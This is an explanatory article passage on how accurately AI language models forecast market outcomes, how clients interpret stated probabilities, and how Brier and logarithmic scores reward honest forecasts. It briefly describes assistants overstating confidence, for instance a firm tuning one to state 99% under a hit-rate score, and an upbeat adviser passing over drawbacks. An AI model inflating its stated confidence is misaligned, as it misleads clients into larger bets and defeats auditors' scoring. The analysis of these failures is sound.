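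The recipe would need changes for market forecasts. Fifty attempts at a mathematical problem show how hard it is for the model. Fifty attempts to say whether bank shares rose last June are all scored against one outcome, so the success rate partly reflects how that event turned out. Developers of forecasting models therefore train on many different events. The table's row for further training shows Future-as-a-label-32B, which is Qwen3-32B trained with rewards for accurate probabilities on 5,120 questions from news articles. It did well on Metaculus and Polymarket but worse than the original Qwen3-32B on Kalshi. A smaller model, OpenForecaster-8B, improved on its starting point on both sets, so the gains from this kind of training can carry over to new questions, but not reliably.

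### Level with the professionals

Despite these calibration problems, the best AI systems now match very good human forecasters. Wilson's comparison for summer 2026 ended in a statistical tie. The two teams finished 0.26 points apart, and if they were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time. The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

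On a yes-or-no question, Metaculus calculates these points by dividing one team's probability for the actual outcome by the other's, taking the natural logarithm, and multiplying by 100. A gap of 20 points is like giving 49% to the actual outcome when the professionals gave 60%, and a gap of 0.26 is like giving 59.8%. Individually, four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot.

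Other comparisons have produced similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. De Neufville works with Preseen, which builds such systems.

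A model can rank forecasts correctly by likelihood even when its stated probabilities are wrong, so good forecasts can come with poor raw confidence. Suppose a model states 90% for 100 conjectures, of which 75 come true, and 60% for another 100, of which 50 come true. Its Brier score is 0.235, slightly worse than the 0.234 it would get by always stating the overall rate of 62.5%. If a correction changes 90% to 75% and 60% to 50%, the score falls to 0.219, which beats the base rate without any new information about the events.

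The systems that compete with professionals also do more than state a number. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and filters the results for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability. KalshiBench tested single answers from models that were given no news. Part of the difference is also that its models date from 2025 and newer ones are better.

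Wilson's tie involved only the ten best of 274 bots, and an investment assistant may be more like an average bot than one of those ten. If a client asks a chatbot about bank funds and gets "57%" within seconds, the number may come from a single pass without research, averaging or correction. The tie is evidence about that 57% only if the assistant uses a comparable system and its developer has checked it on similar questions.

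## How well do language models judge uncertainty about markets?

A model that forecasts elections or company announcements well may still forecast share returns poorly. By the time it reads a piece of news, traders have usually moved the price in response, so a good forecast would need information that the price doesn't yet reflect. In most studies so far, language models show no sign of having such information, and their forecasts are overconfident.

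### Forecasts from past returns

*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 1,283 past contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten shares by how well they expected them to do over the next week. The model received twelve weekly returns for each share, without company names, so that it couldn't recall what happened next. Its rankings gave the latest week more than ten times as much weight as the week before, compared with about three times for human players. In the same data, shares that had just risen tended to fall back, so the shares that GPT-4o and the players ranked higher tended to do slightly worse. GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 73%, and adjusting its forecasts for that confidence didn't make them more accurate.

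To test GPT-4o's prediction intervals, Chen and colleagues picked 500 random cases from 1926 to 2023, each covering one share in one month. They showed the model up to ten years of the share's monthly returns and asked for the next month's expected return and an 80% prediction interval. In the 485 usable answers, the model's expected return averaged 2.0%. The past returns it was shown averaged 1.38%, and the actual returns for the next month averaged 1.12%.

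The model's intervals contained the actual return 69.3% of the time. Intervals between the 10th and 90th percentiles of past returns would have contained it 78.0% of the time. The actual return was above the model's interval in 19.3% of cases and below it in 11.4%, because the model underestimated how often a single share makes a very large gain. An earlier version of the paper, by Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), used 10,000 cases and found a much smaller shortfall, with 76.9% for GPT-4o and 79.0% for the percentiles. The size of the shortfall is therefore uncertain, but the percentiles of past returns did better in both versions.

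Better instructions hardly improved the model's forecasts. Chen and colleagues told it to think step by step, use a statistical model, or avoid human biases, and also tried a prompt based on research into such biases. Its expected return stayed 0.56 to 0.87 percentage points a month above the historical average. The format of the data mattered more. GPT-4o's forecasts were 1.76 percentage points higher when it was given a bar chart of past returns than when it was given a line chart of prices for the same share.

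### Intervals from newer models and from finance chiefs

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 newer models on 1,000 questions with numerical answers, such as the size of the world's silver deficit in 2025. The models could search a fixed collection of news articles, all published before the events, and had to give 90% intervals, which should contain the correct answer 90% of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave intervals that contained it only 79.1% of the time. If its errors followed a normal distribution, its intervals would have to be about 30% wider to reach 90%.

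Only about a quarter of these questions concerned business, finance or technology, and the test did not focus on market returns. The wording of the request still affected the results. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for an interval without specifying a percentage, the share of true answers inside GPT-5.4's intervals fell from 75.3% to 68.2%.

Human experts can do far worse. Since 2001, a survey has asked chief financial officers for an 80% interval for the S&P 500's return over the next year. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) found that only 36% of actual returns fell inside these intervals. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) added later surveys, in which the figure was 24.0%, lowering the overall figure to 31.5%.

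| Forecaster | Quantity | Stated | Inside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One share's return over a month | 80% | 69.3% |
| Percentiles of past returns | One share's return over a month | 80% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mixed numerical questions | 90% | 79.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Mixed numerical questions | 90% | 61.5% |
| Finance chiefs, 2001–2011 | S&P 500 return over a year | 80% | 36% |
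| Finance chiefs, after mid-2011 | S&P 500 return over a year | 80% | 24.0% |

The finance chiefs' average forecast was about right, at 5.0% a year. Their intervals were 14.3 percentage points wide on average, but 80% of yearly returns since 1950 fell in a range 40.6 points wide, from −12.5% to 28.1%. After a miss, they widened their next interval by only about two points, and by the ninth miss they no longer widened it.

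This doesn't prove that GPT-4o understands risk better than a finance chief. The model was given ten years of returns, and people also do better when they see such data. The finance chiefs' thousands of answers also cover only a small number of market outcomes. In early 2008, for example, all 280 respondents missed the same outcome.

### Why overconfidence costs money

*Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (Bell, Haghani and White, 2026) describes an Elm Wealth experiment that tested how models turn a view of the market into a bet. The models saw news from after the prices at which they bet. For example, a model might read Wednesday's front page, which reported Tuesday's events, and then bet at Monday's closing prices. Each model started with $1 million and bet on US shares and government bonds on 15 days between 2008 and 2022.

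| Model | Direction right | Average stock position | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% | 10.8 × capital | $2.59 million |
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 6.9 × capital | $1.47 million |
| Grok 4 Fast | 48.8% | 11.9 × capital | $0.97 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.3% | 11.7 × capital | $0.49 million |

Claude's 60.7% is weaker evidence than it seems, because each model played the same 15 days ten times and so had only 30 market moves to predict. Coin tosses would get at least 18 of 30 right about 18% of the time. An assistant with only today's newspaper should also do worse than Claude did.

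The problem with bet sizes is clearer. Bell and colleagues told the models to play as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor with all their financial wealth at stake, which calls for caution. In a version with more reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained an average of 8.3% a day but lost nearly half its money, because its daily returns had a standard deviation of 53.3%. The compound return is roughly the average return minus half the variance, or 0.083 − 0.533²/2, which is about −6% a day. For example, a gain of 50% followed by a loss of 50% averages zero but turns €100 into €75.

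All four models could explain the Kelly criterion, a formula for the stake that makes capital grow fastest over many bets. For a bet at even odds, where a win pays as much as a loss costs, the stake is f = 2p − 1, where p is the chance of winning. The expected growth in the logarithm of capital is:

growth per bet = p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

Suppose a model predicts direction correctly 55% of the time. The best stake is then 10% of capital, and the expected growth is about +0.005 per bet. The next table shows the results if the model states a higher probability and the client bets accordingly. The last column assumes the client starts with €10,000 and wins exactly 55 of 100 bets.

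| Stated probability | Stake | Growth per bet | Capital after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | +0.005 | €16,500 |
| 60% | 20% | −0.0001 | €9,860 |
| 70% | 40% | −0.045 | €113 |
| 99% | 98% | −1.38 | Practically nothing |

Overstating the probability by five percentage points wipes out the benefit of being right 55% of the time. Stating a probability of 99% typically shrinks the client's capital to a quarter of its size with each bet. Overstatement does less damage with ordinary investments, because a broad fund hardly ever loses everything in one step, but borrowing to invest brings a client closer to these losses.

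Singh and Rezaeimanesh (2026) tested a similar rule on real shares in *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets*. Nine open-weight models (ones anyone can download) read news about Nasdaq-100 companies, predicted whether each share would rise or fall, and stated a confidence, p. The researchers made each position proportional to 2p − 1 and used 2021 data to target an annual volatility (standard deviation of returns) of 5%. In 2022 and 2023, the portfolio based on Qwen2.5-7B's raw confidence was 2.3 to 2.8 times as volatile as intended. In a separate test of next-day direction, two of the models were right 50.3% to 51.8% of the time, whereas always giving the more common answer would have been right 53.8% of the time.

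Correcting the nine models' stated confidence and refitting the position sizes raised their combined return, after a penalty for risk, from 2.7% to 12.0% a year. But refitting with randomly shuffled results produced more than half of that gain, which means much of it didn't come from knowing when the models were right. With yearly refits from 2022 to 2025, the gain for five of the models was about one percentage point, which could be due to chance.

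### Look-ahead bias

Look-ahead bias is the error of testing a forecaster on events whose outcomes it could already know. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The correlation between its ranking of the moves and the actual ranking was 0.69. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which could be chance.

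Future information can also leak in through the test data. Wang tested a simple rule that bought a share for a day after good news and bet against it after bad news. In 2026 the rule seemed to earn 0.32% a trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date, which let it trade on a 16:05 headline at the 16:00 closing price. When Wang used each headline only after it was published and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.067% a trade.

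*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites work showing that telling a model to forget later events doesn't reproduce real ignorance. Hiding names and dates helps, though a model may still recognise a famous crash from the pattern of prices. Bell and colleagues checked most of the models' written reasoning for signs that they had used market data. This is a weak safeguard because written reasoning can leave out what influenced a model's answer, as Sarfati and colleagues found.

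The researcher may know the outcomes too. In *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting*, Mohanty (2026) discloses having seen the S&P 500's returns for the test period before finishing the test's design. Such knowledge could influence which prompt or method a researcher keeps, even if the model has no information about the outcomes.

Simulated returns avoid the problem of memory because they never happened. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents examined such returns, built a forecasting model and gave the probability that it would beat a simple historical average in later data. When the agents concluded that returns were predictable, they were far too confident:

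| Agent | Average stated probability | Beat the average |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 59% | 41% |
| Sol | 69% | 48% |
| Terra | 66% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 8% |

However, simulated markets leave out much of what moves real ones. For real markets, only a conjecture recorded before the event rules out all these leaks. But such tests are slow, and nobody can repeat them because each trading day happens only once.

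### Live tests in 2026

For *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected daily "buy" and "sell" recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large, mostly technology shares between February and November 2026. Zhang scored each recommendation as a conjecture that the share would be higher or lower about a month later. Each model was right 54% to 56% of the time.

When the three models each gave a call on the same share, all the calls were "buy" in 97.0% of cases in calm markets and 95.6% of cases after the market had fallen. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96. By Zhang's formula, 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96), the three models were equivalent to only 1.03 independent ones. A client who consults three assistants may therefore learn little more than from consulting one.

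The unanimous "buys" were right 7 to 9 percentage points more often than these shares rose in general. That may reflect some skill, but Zhang did not adjust this comparison for risk, and the record covers only one market over nine months. The calls also had no probabilities, so they can't show whether the models were well calibrated.

Language models have done badly in trading tests. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers two groups of AI agents that traded cryptocurrencies. In the first, 3,505 agents traded their users' real money for 21 days. In the second, most agents traded simulated money at live prices. Neither group could predict whether prices would rise or fall, and the second lost money. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a test in which six leading models traded real money on prediction markets. Most lost money,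 with losses of 16% to 31% on Kalshi. Like clients' returns, these results are only indirect evidence about the forecasts behind them.

Wang's main test replayed the market from January to November 2026, as well as 2020 and 2022, and released each headline only after its publication time. Six models made 91 runs. None earned a statistically significant alpha, the part of a return not explained by movements in the whole market or in types of share. In 2026 no model averaged more than 8.1%, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 12.1%. The models' trades did about as well as trades in randomly chosen shares from the same sector, and two of the models earned about as much when Wang removed the news. The six ranged from a small open-weight model to mid-size commercial ones, so a stronger model might do better.

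### If markets are efficient, is scoring pointless?

In an efficient market, prices already reflect what is publicly known. If everybody could see that a bank fund had a 70% chance of beating the market, investors would buy it until its price rose enough to remove the advantage. An honest assistant would then give a probability close to the base rate for almost every question about direction, and a client would learn nothing new from its record. Results from Wang, and from Singh and Rezaeimanesh, suggest that this is nearly true for large American shares.

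The objection holds only if assistants accurately state how uncertain their predictions are, and only scoring can check that. Suppose one fund beats another 52% of the time. An assistant that always states 52% gets a Brier score of 0.250, while one that always states 70% gets 0.282. Neither can predict which fund will do better, but the second would lead clients to make much larger bets. Models may also sometimes beat the base rate. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which GPT models successfully predicted daily returns from news headlines. Scoring conjectures made in advance would show whether models can still do this.

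Clients may also ask how volatile prices will be, which can be forecast without knowing whether they will rise or fall. Volatility is easier to forecast than direction because turbulent days tend to come in clusters. A standard method, used in *Aggregate Calibration Can Mask Stress-State Undercoverage* (2026), predicts the gap between tomorrow's highest and lowest price from the gap on the last trading day and its averages over the last 5 and 22 trading days. Option prices provide another forecast, because options cost more when traders expect large moves.

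A language model may add little to these methods. Mohanty had GPT-5.6 Luna rate the importance of each day's headlines, but the ratings didn't improve forecasts of next-day risk based on option prices. Simply counting the headlines slightly improved one of the four forecasts. An assistant should probably take its volatility forecast from one of these methods and explain it. The forecast still needs scoring, because intervals that are wide enough on average can be too narrow in a crisis, when the client most needs them.

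A volatility forecast helps to estimate drawdown (the fall from a previous peak) and the chance of missing a financial goal. The client with €50,000 in savings must pay €48,000 in tax in June. Suppose the bank fund has an expected return of 3% over six months and a volatility of 17% a year, or 12% over six months. If returns follow a normal distribution, the client has a 28% chance of being unable to pay with all the money in the fund, 18% with half in the fund and half in cash, and close to zero with only a tenth in the fund.

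These probabilities depend partly on the expected return, which is hard to forecast. But lowering the expected return from 3% to 2% raises the chance of missing the payment only from 28% to 31%. Changing how much the client invests has a much larger effect. The assistant can therefore say something useful and testable about the tax bill without knowing whether bank shares will rise.

An assistant also helps the client by admitting that it has no edge. If its probability that the bank fund will do better drops from 57% to 52%, the Kelly stake for a bet at even odds falls from 14% of capital to 4%. The client then has little reason to hold much of the bank fund or pay its higher fees.

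## How do clients read a stated probability?

A client may read "57%" differently from how the assistant meant it. Clients disagree even more about the meaning of the words that usually replace such numbers. Intelligence agencies, whose readers also have to act on judgements about uncertain events, faced this problem long before investment assistants did.

### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked in the office that wrote it, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65% in favour of an attack, but the official and his colleagues had assumed a much lower figure. When Kent asked the other members of the board that had approved the sentence, their answers ranged from 20%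 to 80%.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table that tied a few phrases to odds. "Probable" stood for 75%, give or take about 12 percentage points, and "almost certain" for 93%, give or take about 6. Some colleagues laughed. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", thought words couldn't be defined this way, and one accused him of giving language a "bogus precision". Kent gave up on getting an agreed vocabulary.

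Readers still disagree about what such phrases mean. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a survey by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin in which most of the 1,700 respondents put a "real possibility" somewhere between about 20% and 80%, the same range as on Kent's board. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* presents a larger online quiz from 2026, in which people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. In *Tidy Tuesday*, Thimons (2026) calculated the spread of the answers from 5,174 people. The last column below leaves out the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of the answers.

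| Phrase | Median answer | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Better than even | 60% | 51–65% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| About even | 50% | 50% |
| Could happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |

In the quiz, the median reader took "realistic possibility" to mean a higher probability than the 40–50% it officially means in British intelligence reports. Most people who took the quiz were highly educated native English speakers, so clients with other backgrounds may read the phrases differently.

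Readers seem to agree fairly well on "likely" in this table, but the remaining disagreement matters for both scoring and investing. If a "likely" event doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.36 for a reader who took the word to mean 60% and 0.72 for one who took it to mean 85%. For a bet at even odds, the Kelly formula gives a stake of 20% of capital for the first reader and 70% for the second. The same reader may also understand a word differently from one subject to the next. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of research, notes that the reading can depend on how common the reader thinks the event is. "Likely" might therefore suggest a lower probability for a bank's collapse than for a rise in its shares.

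### A number beside the word

An organisation can keep using words for probabilities and define them in a table, as US intelligence agencies do. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether readers use such a table. They gave 924 people eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. One group saw only the words. The other groups could also see the official range by clicking a link to the table, by holding the mouse over the phrase, or in brackets after the phrase.

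Wintle and colleagues measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official one. "Likely" officially means 55–80%. If a reader answers 65–90%, the two ranges share 15 of the 35 points they cover together, an overlap of 43%.

| Format | Average overlap | Best guess within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
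| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Printing the numbers in the sentence doubled the overlap, while the link to the table hardly increased it. Only 47% of the people who had the link clicked it, and those who did looked up two of the eight sentences on average, so the table was open for only about 12% of the sentences. Even when the range was printed in the sentence, 18% of best guesses fell outside it.

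The order of the words and the number can also affect how people read a probability. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues that compared "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely [20% chance]" and "20% chance [unlikely]". When "unlikely" came first or stood alone, people were more inclined to think of outcomes at the very end of the possible range, or beyond it. They didn't do this when the number came first.

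An assistant that adds a word to "57%" should therefore put it after the number and choose it carefully. "Likely" would be correct by the official US definition, but the median reader in Kucharski's quiz took it to mean 75%. "Slightly better than even" would be closer.

### When a language model sounds sure

Most chatbots don't give a probability unless the user asks, so users judge an answer by its tone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well this worked for 301 people. In the first experiment, 122 of them read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, with the model's usual explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' token probabilities, which the participants couldn't see.

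A right answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The token probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt that was missing from the models' usual explanations.

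In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations of varying length that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The more certain the wording, the more likely they thought the answer was to be right. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, though the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's token probability, people's estimates were closer to the truth. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because most of them knew too little about the subject to find a better answer. An investor who learns that a forecast is doubtful may likewise not know what to do instead.

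An earlier experiment did find that hedging improved decisions. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right.

Hedges are useful only if they appear where the answer is more likely to be wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read exchanges in which an AI worker replied to instructions to place puzzle pieces, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the worker had placed the piece correctly. When the replies were generic, the average rating was 77.6, and people rated right and wrong placements the same. When the replies were hedged, the average fell to 56.1, and people rated right placements 27.7 points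 higher than wrong ones, which was about as good as letting them see the board. In a small extra group, which read hedges that the model had produced by itself, the difference was only 8.8 points, so these hedges made people more doubtful in general without helping them much to tell right placements from wrong ones.

The same would happen with an investment assistant that said 57% about every fund. Clients would be suitably cautious, but they couldn't use the number to choose between conjectures.

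#### What people think "85%" means

For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151. In the survey, 72% said it was important to know when a chatbot is not confident about financial planning. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways respondents checked an answer.

In the interviews, people interpreted confidence percentages differently. Some took "85%" as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it to mean that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the cited source. One participant assumed high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people changed their interpretation during the interview.

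In the experiment, each person saw one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or a drug dose. Some answers came with sources, some with a confidence label or percentage, and some with neither. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, a tiny difference given that the percentages shown were 85% for high confidence and 30% for low. People initially trusted answers with a percentage slightly less than answers with a plain "high" or "low" label, by about an eighth of a standard deviation.

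Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer measurably affected their trust. The gap in trust between right and wrong answers was almost two standard deviations. Trust also fell further on average among people who had seen a high-confidence marker than among those who had seen a low-confidence one.

Investors rarely get such clear feedback. They wait six months for the result, and one failed conjecture stated at 57% is almost no evidence about the assistant's quality. A client who reacts as these participants did will drop a well-calibrated assistant after one bad result and keep a reckless one after a lucky result. Showing clients how earlier conjectures turned out might correct this, though Warren and colleagues didn't test it.

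More detail about uncertainty isn't always better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several displays in a large experiment and reports that marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often, without making them better at spotting its errors. A structured display, showing uncertainty for separate relations within the answer, led people to click fewer links and search the web less. They seem to have treated the display as a substitute for checking.

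### Do clients prefer a confident adviser?

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, studied financial advice directly. They recruited 64 people at a university and analysed results from 60. Each person played an investor with given preferences, such as steady dividends, and discussed four shares with an adviser based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. The participants then ranked the shares, and the researchers measured the correlation between each ranking and a financial expert's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

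In one half of the study, people used both an adviser that knew their preferences and one that didn't. The correlation was 0.31 with the personalised adviser and 0.11 with the other. When the personalised adviser had misunderstood the preferences, the correlation fell to −0.23, so people tended to favour the wrong shares. Yet they rated the two advisers almost equally for trust and for understanding their needs.

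The other half compared an extroverted adviser with a conscientious one. The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one used more negative and uncertain words. People's rankings correlated with the expert's at 0.12 after talking to the extroverted adviser and at 0.26 after the conscientious one. But people were more willing to use the extroverted adviser again, at 5.5 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale.

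This is a reason to be wary of judging an assistant by its users' satisfaction, but it is weaker evidence that clients want false certainty. The personalities also differed in warmth and openness, so people may have liked the friendliness and put up with the certainty. Only 31 people took part in this comparison, the money was imaginary, and Takayanagi and colleagues report no significance test for the difference between 0.12 and 0.26. The expert's ranking also measured how well the shares suited the investor, not how they later performed.

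### False precision or hidden error?

The case against numerical probabilities is partly right, because "57%" implies that someone has distinguished it from 56%, and a language model may not have done so. Kent's opponents would add that a vague judgement should be expressed in vague words.

A reader who sees "likely" usually forms a fairly definite idea of the probability, and different readers form different ideas, so the word doesn't convey the vagueness the writer intended. The writer can't tell what probability each reader has in mind, and an auditor can't score the sentence. The assistant can admit uncertainty better by giving a prediction interval and saying how it arrived at the number.

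Rounding is another remedy, and it loses little accuracy. If the true chance is 57% and the assistant says 60%, its expected Brier score is worse by only 0.03², or 0.0009. But rounding to the nearest ten would mislead in this case, because the assistant's 57% would become 60% and the base rate of 52% would become 50%, doubling the apparent advantage from five points to ten. Rounding both to the nearest five, to 55% and 50%, would keep the advantage at five points. If the assistant rounds, the record must contain the rounded number, because that is what the client heard.

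An eight-year trial in a Canadian intelligence unit, described by Wintle and colleagues, suggests that professionals can get used to numbers. Analysts had to add figures such as "1/10" to phrases such as "very unlikely". They resisted at first, partly because the figures might look like scientific measurements. Barnes, who led the trial, reported that the analysts later accepted the figures and gave more attention to their judgements.

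The commercial objection is harder to answer. If clients prefer a cheerful adviser, a firm that states 57% may lose them to one that doesn't. Warren and colleagues found that percentages reduced trust only slightly, and that initial trust did not differ significantly between percentages and no indicator. An assistant could probably also be friendly without overstating its forecasts.

On balance, the evidence favours stating probabilities as numbers, mainly because readers understand numbers more consistently and can check them later. It doesn't show that numbers lead clients to make better investments.

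### Laying out the bank-fund conjecture

A possible compromise is a short message with the number, the base rate and the possible loss, and a link to the full record. For the client who is considering a move from a broad European fund to a bank fund, it might read:

"There is a 57% chance that the bank fund will return more than your current fund between 7 December 2026 and 7 June 2027. It has done so in 52% of past six-month periods, so I see only a small advantage. For every €10,000 you move, you have a one-in-ten chance of ending up more than €900 worse off than if you had stayed, and a one-in-ten chance of ending up more than €1,200 better off. Both funds could lose money."

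The message gives 57% as the probability of an event. The wording "I am 57% confident in this answer" would invite the misreadings found in the interviews, such as the belief that 57% of the answer is accurate. The message also includes the dates, so a client who never opens the record knows when to check.

Clients can't tell how much the assistant claims to know unless they also see the base rate. LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* tallies 1,206 predictions by 42 market commentators since 2022. The predictions were right 41% of the time, whereas always predicting a rise would have been right 62% of the time. In such a market, "a 60% chance that shares will rise" sounds optimistic but is slightly below the base rate. None of the experiments above tested showing clients a base rate beside a forecast, so the effect on them is still unknown.

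The amounts in euros come from the prediction interval of −9 to +12 percentage points. If the possible differences follow a normal distribution, the average shortfall when the bank fund does worse is about €600. That average is easier to grasp than the €900, but it hides the worse cases. Using €900 also lets an auditor count how often the shortfall exceeds that amount. The €900 is only a comparison with staying put. If the current fund falls 10% and the bank fund does 9 points worse, the client loses €1,900 of the €10,000, so the message needs its last sentence.

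The link is the weakest part of the compromise, because readers in the test by Wintle and colleagues opened the table for about one sentence in eight. The assistant can't rely on the linked record to correct a misleading message, so the message itself has to include anything that could change the client's decision. The record can hold details that auditors need but most clients don't, such as the closing auction and the treatment of fund mergers. It can also hold most of the explanation, because long explanations made people trust answers more without helping them judge those answers.

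The assistant can still adapt its explanation to the client. LeCompte describes an experiment by Alex Kim and four co-authors in which ChatGPT summarised companies' earnings calls for investors with more or less financial knowledge. Summaries that matched the reader's knowledge improved earnings forecasts by 18% for sophisticated participants and 7% for the others, compared with raw transcripts. A beginner might need a sentence explaining what a fund's return is. But the event, dates and probability must stay the same for every client. Otherwise, the assistant will have made several conjectures but recorded only one.

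Clients may find it hard to accept an assistant's answer that it has no view. In one study from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI advice declined to answer 36% of the time. When people could ask an AI, they declined far less often, although they were just as free to decline.

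## How should resolved conjectures be scored?

In June 2027 a stranger can mark the bank-fund conjecture true or false and check whether the difference in returns fell inside the interval. An auditor must then combine many such results into a score. The scoring rule matters because a firm will tune its assistant to do well on it, and under some rules an assistant scores better by exaggerating than by stating the probability it believes.

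### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p. Its Brier score will be (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so its expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on the stated probability p. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals the believed probability q and positive otherwise. A forecaster therefore gets the lowest expected score only by stating its true belief, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. An assistant that believes 57% and states 70% worsens its expected score by 0.13², or about 0.017.

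*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Brier with being the first, in 1950, to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play". John McCarthy stated the general idea clearly in 1956.

A plain hit rate counts a forecast as right if it gave more than 50% to what happened. An assistant that believes an outcome has a 57% chance can expect to be right 57% of the time whether it states 51%, 57% or 99%. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, therefore class this score as proper but not strictly proper. Stating its true belief gives the assistant the best hit rate it can expect, but exaggerating that belief gives the same rate, so a firm that thinks confident answers sell better could have its assistant state 99% every time.

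Averaging the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome is better than averaging the plain gap. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) shows that under the plain gap, a forecaster does best by stating 0% or 100%, unless it believes exactly 50%. For example, a forecaster that believes 57% has an expected gap of 0.49 if it states 57%, but only 0.43 if it states 100%.

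For the bank-fund conjecture, the stated 57% gives a Brier score of 0.1849 if the conjecture comes true and 0.3249 if it doesn't. The base rate of 52% would have scored 0.2304 or 0.2704, respectively. The assistant beats the base rate by 0.0455 or loses to it by 0.0545. If 57% is the true probability, the average gain is 0.05², or 0.0025, so an auditor needs many conjectures to detect it.

### The logarithmic score

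The main alternative is the logarithmic score, −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is also strictly proper, and lower scores are better. The two scores differ most for confident errors:

| Stated probability | Brier, if true | Brier, if false | Logarithmic, if true | Logarithmic, if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 0.185 | 0.325 | 0.562 | 0.844 |
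| 90% | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.605 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

If a conjecture fails, having given it a probability of 99% instead of 90% raises the Brier score by about a fifth but doubles the logarithmic score. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) notes that, in general, the logarithmic score penalises overconfidence much more harshly than underconfidence, while the Brier score penalises both about equally.

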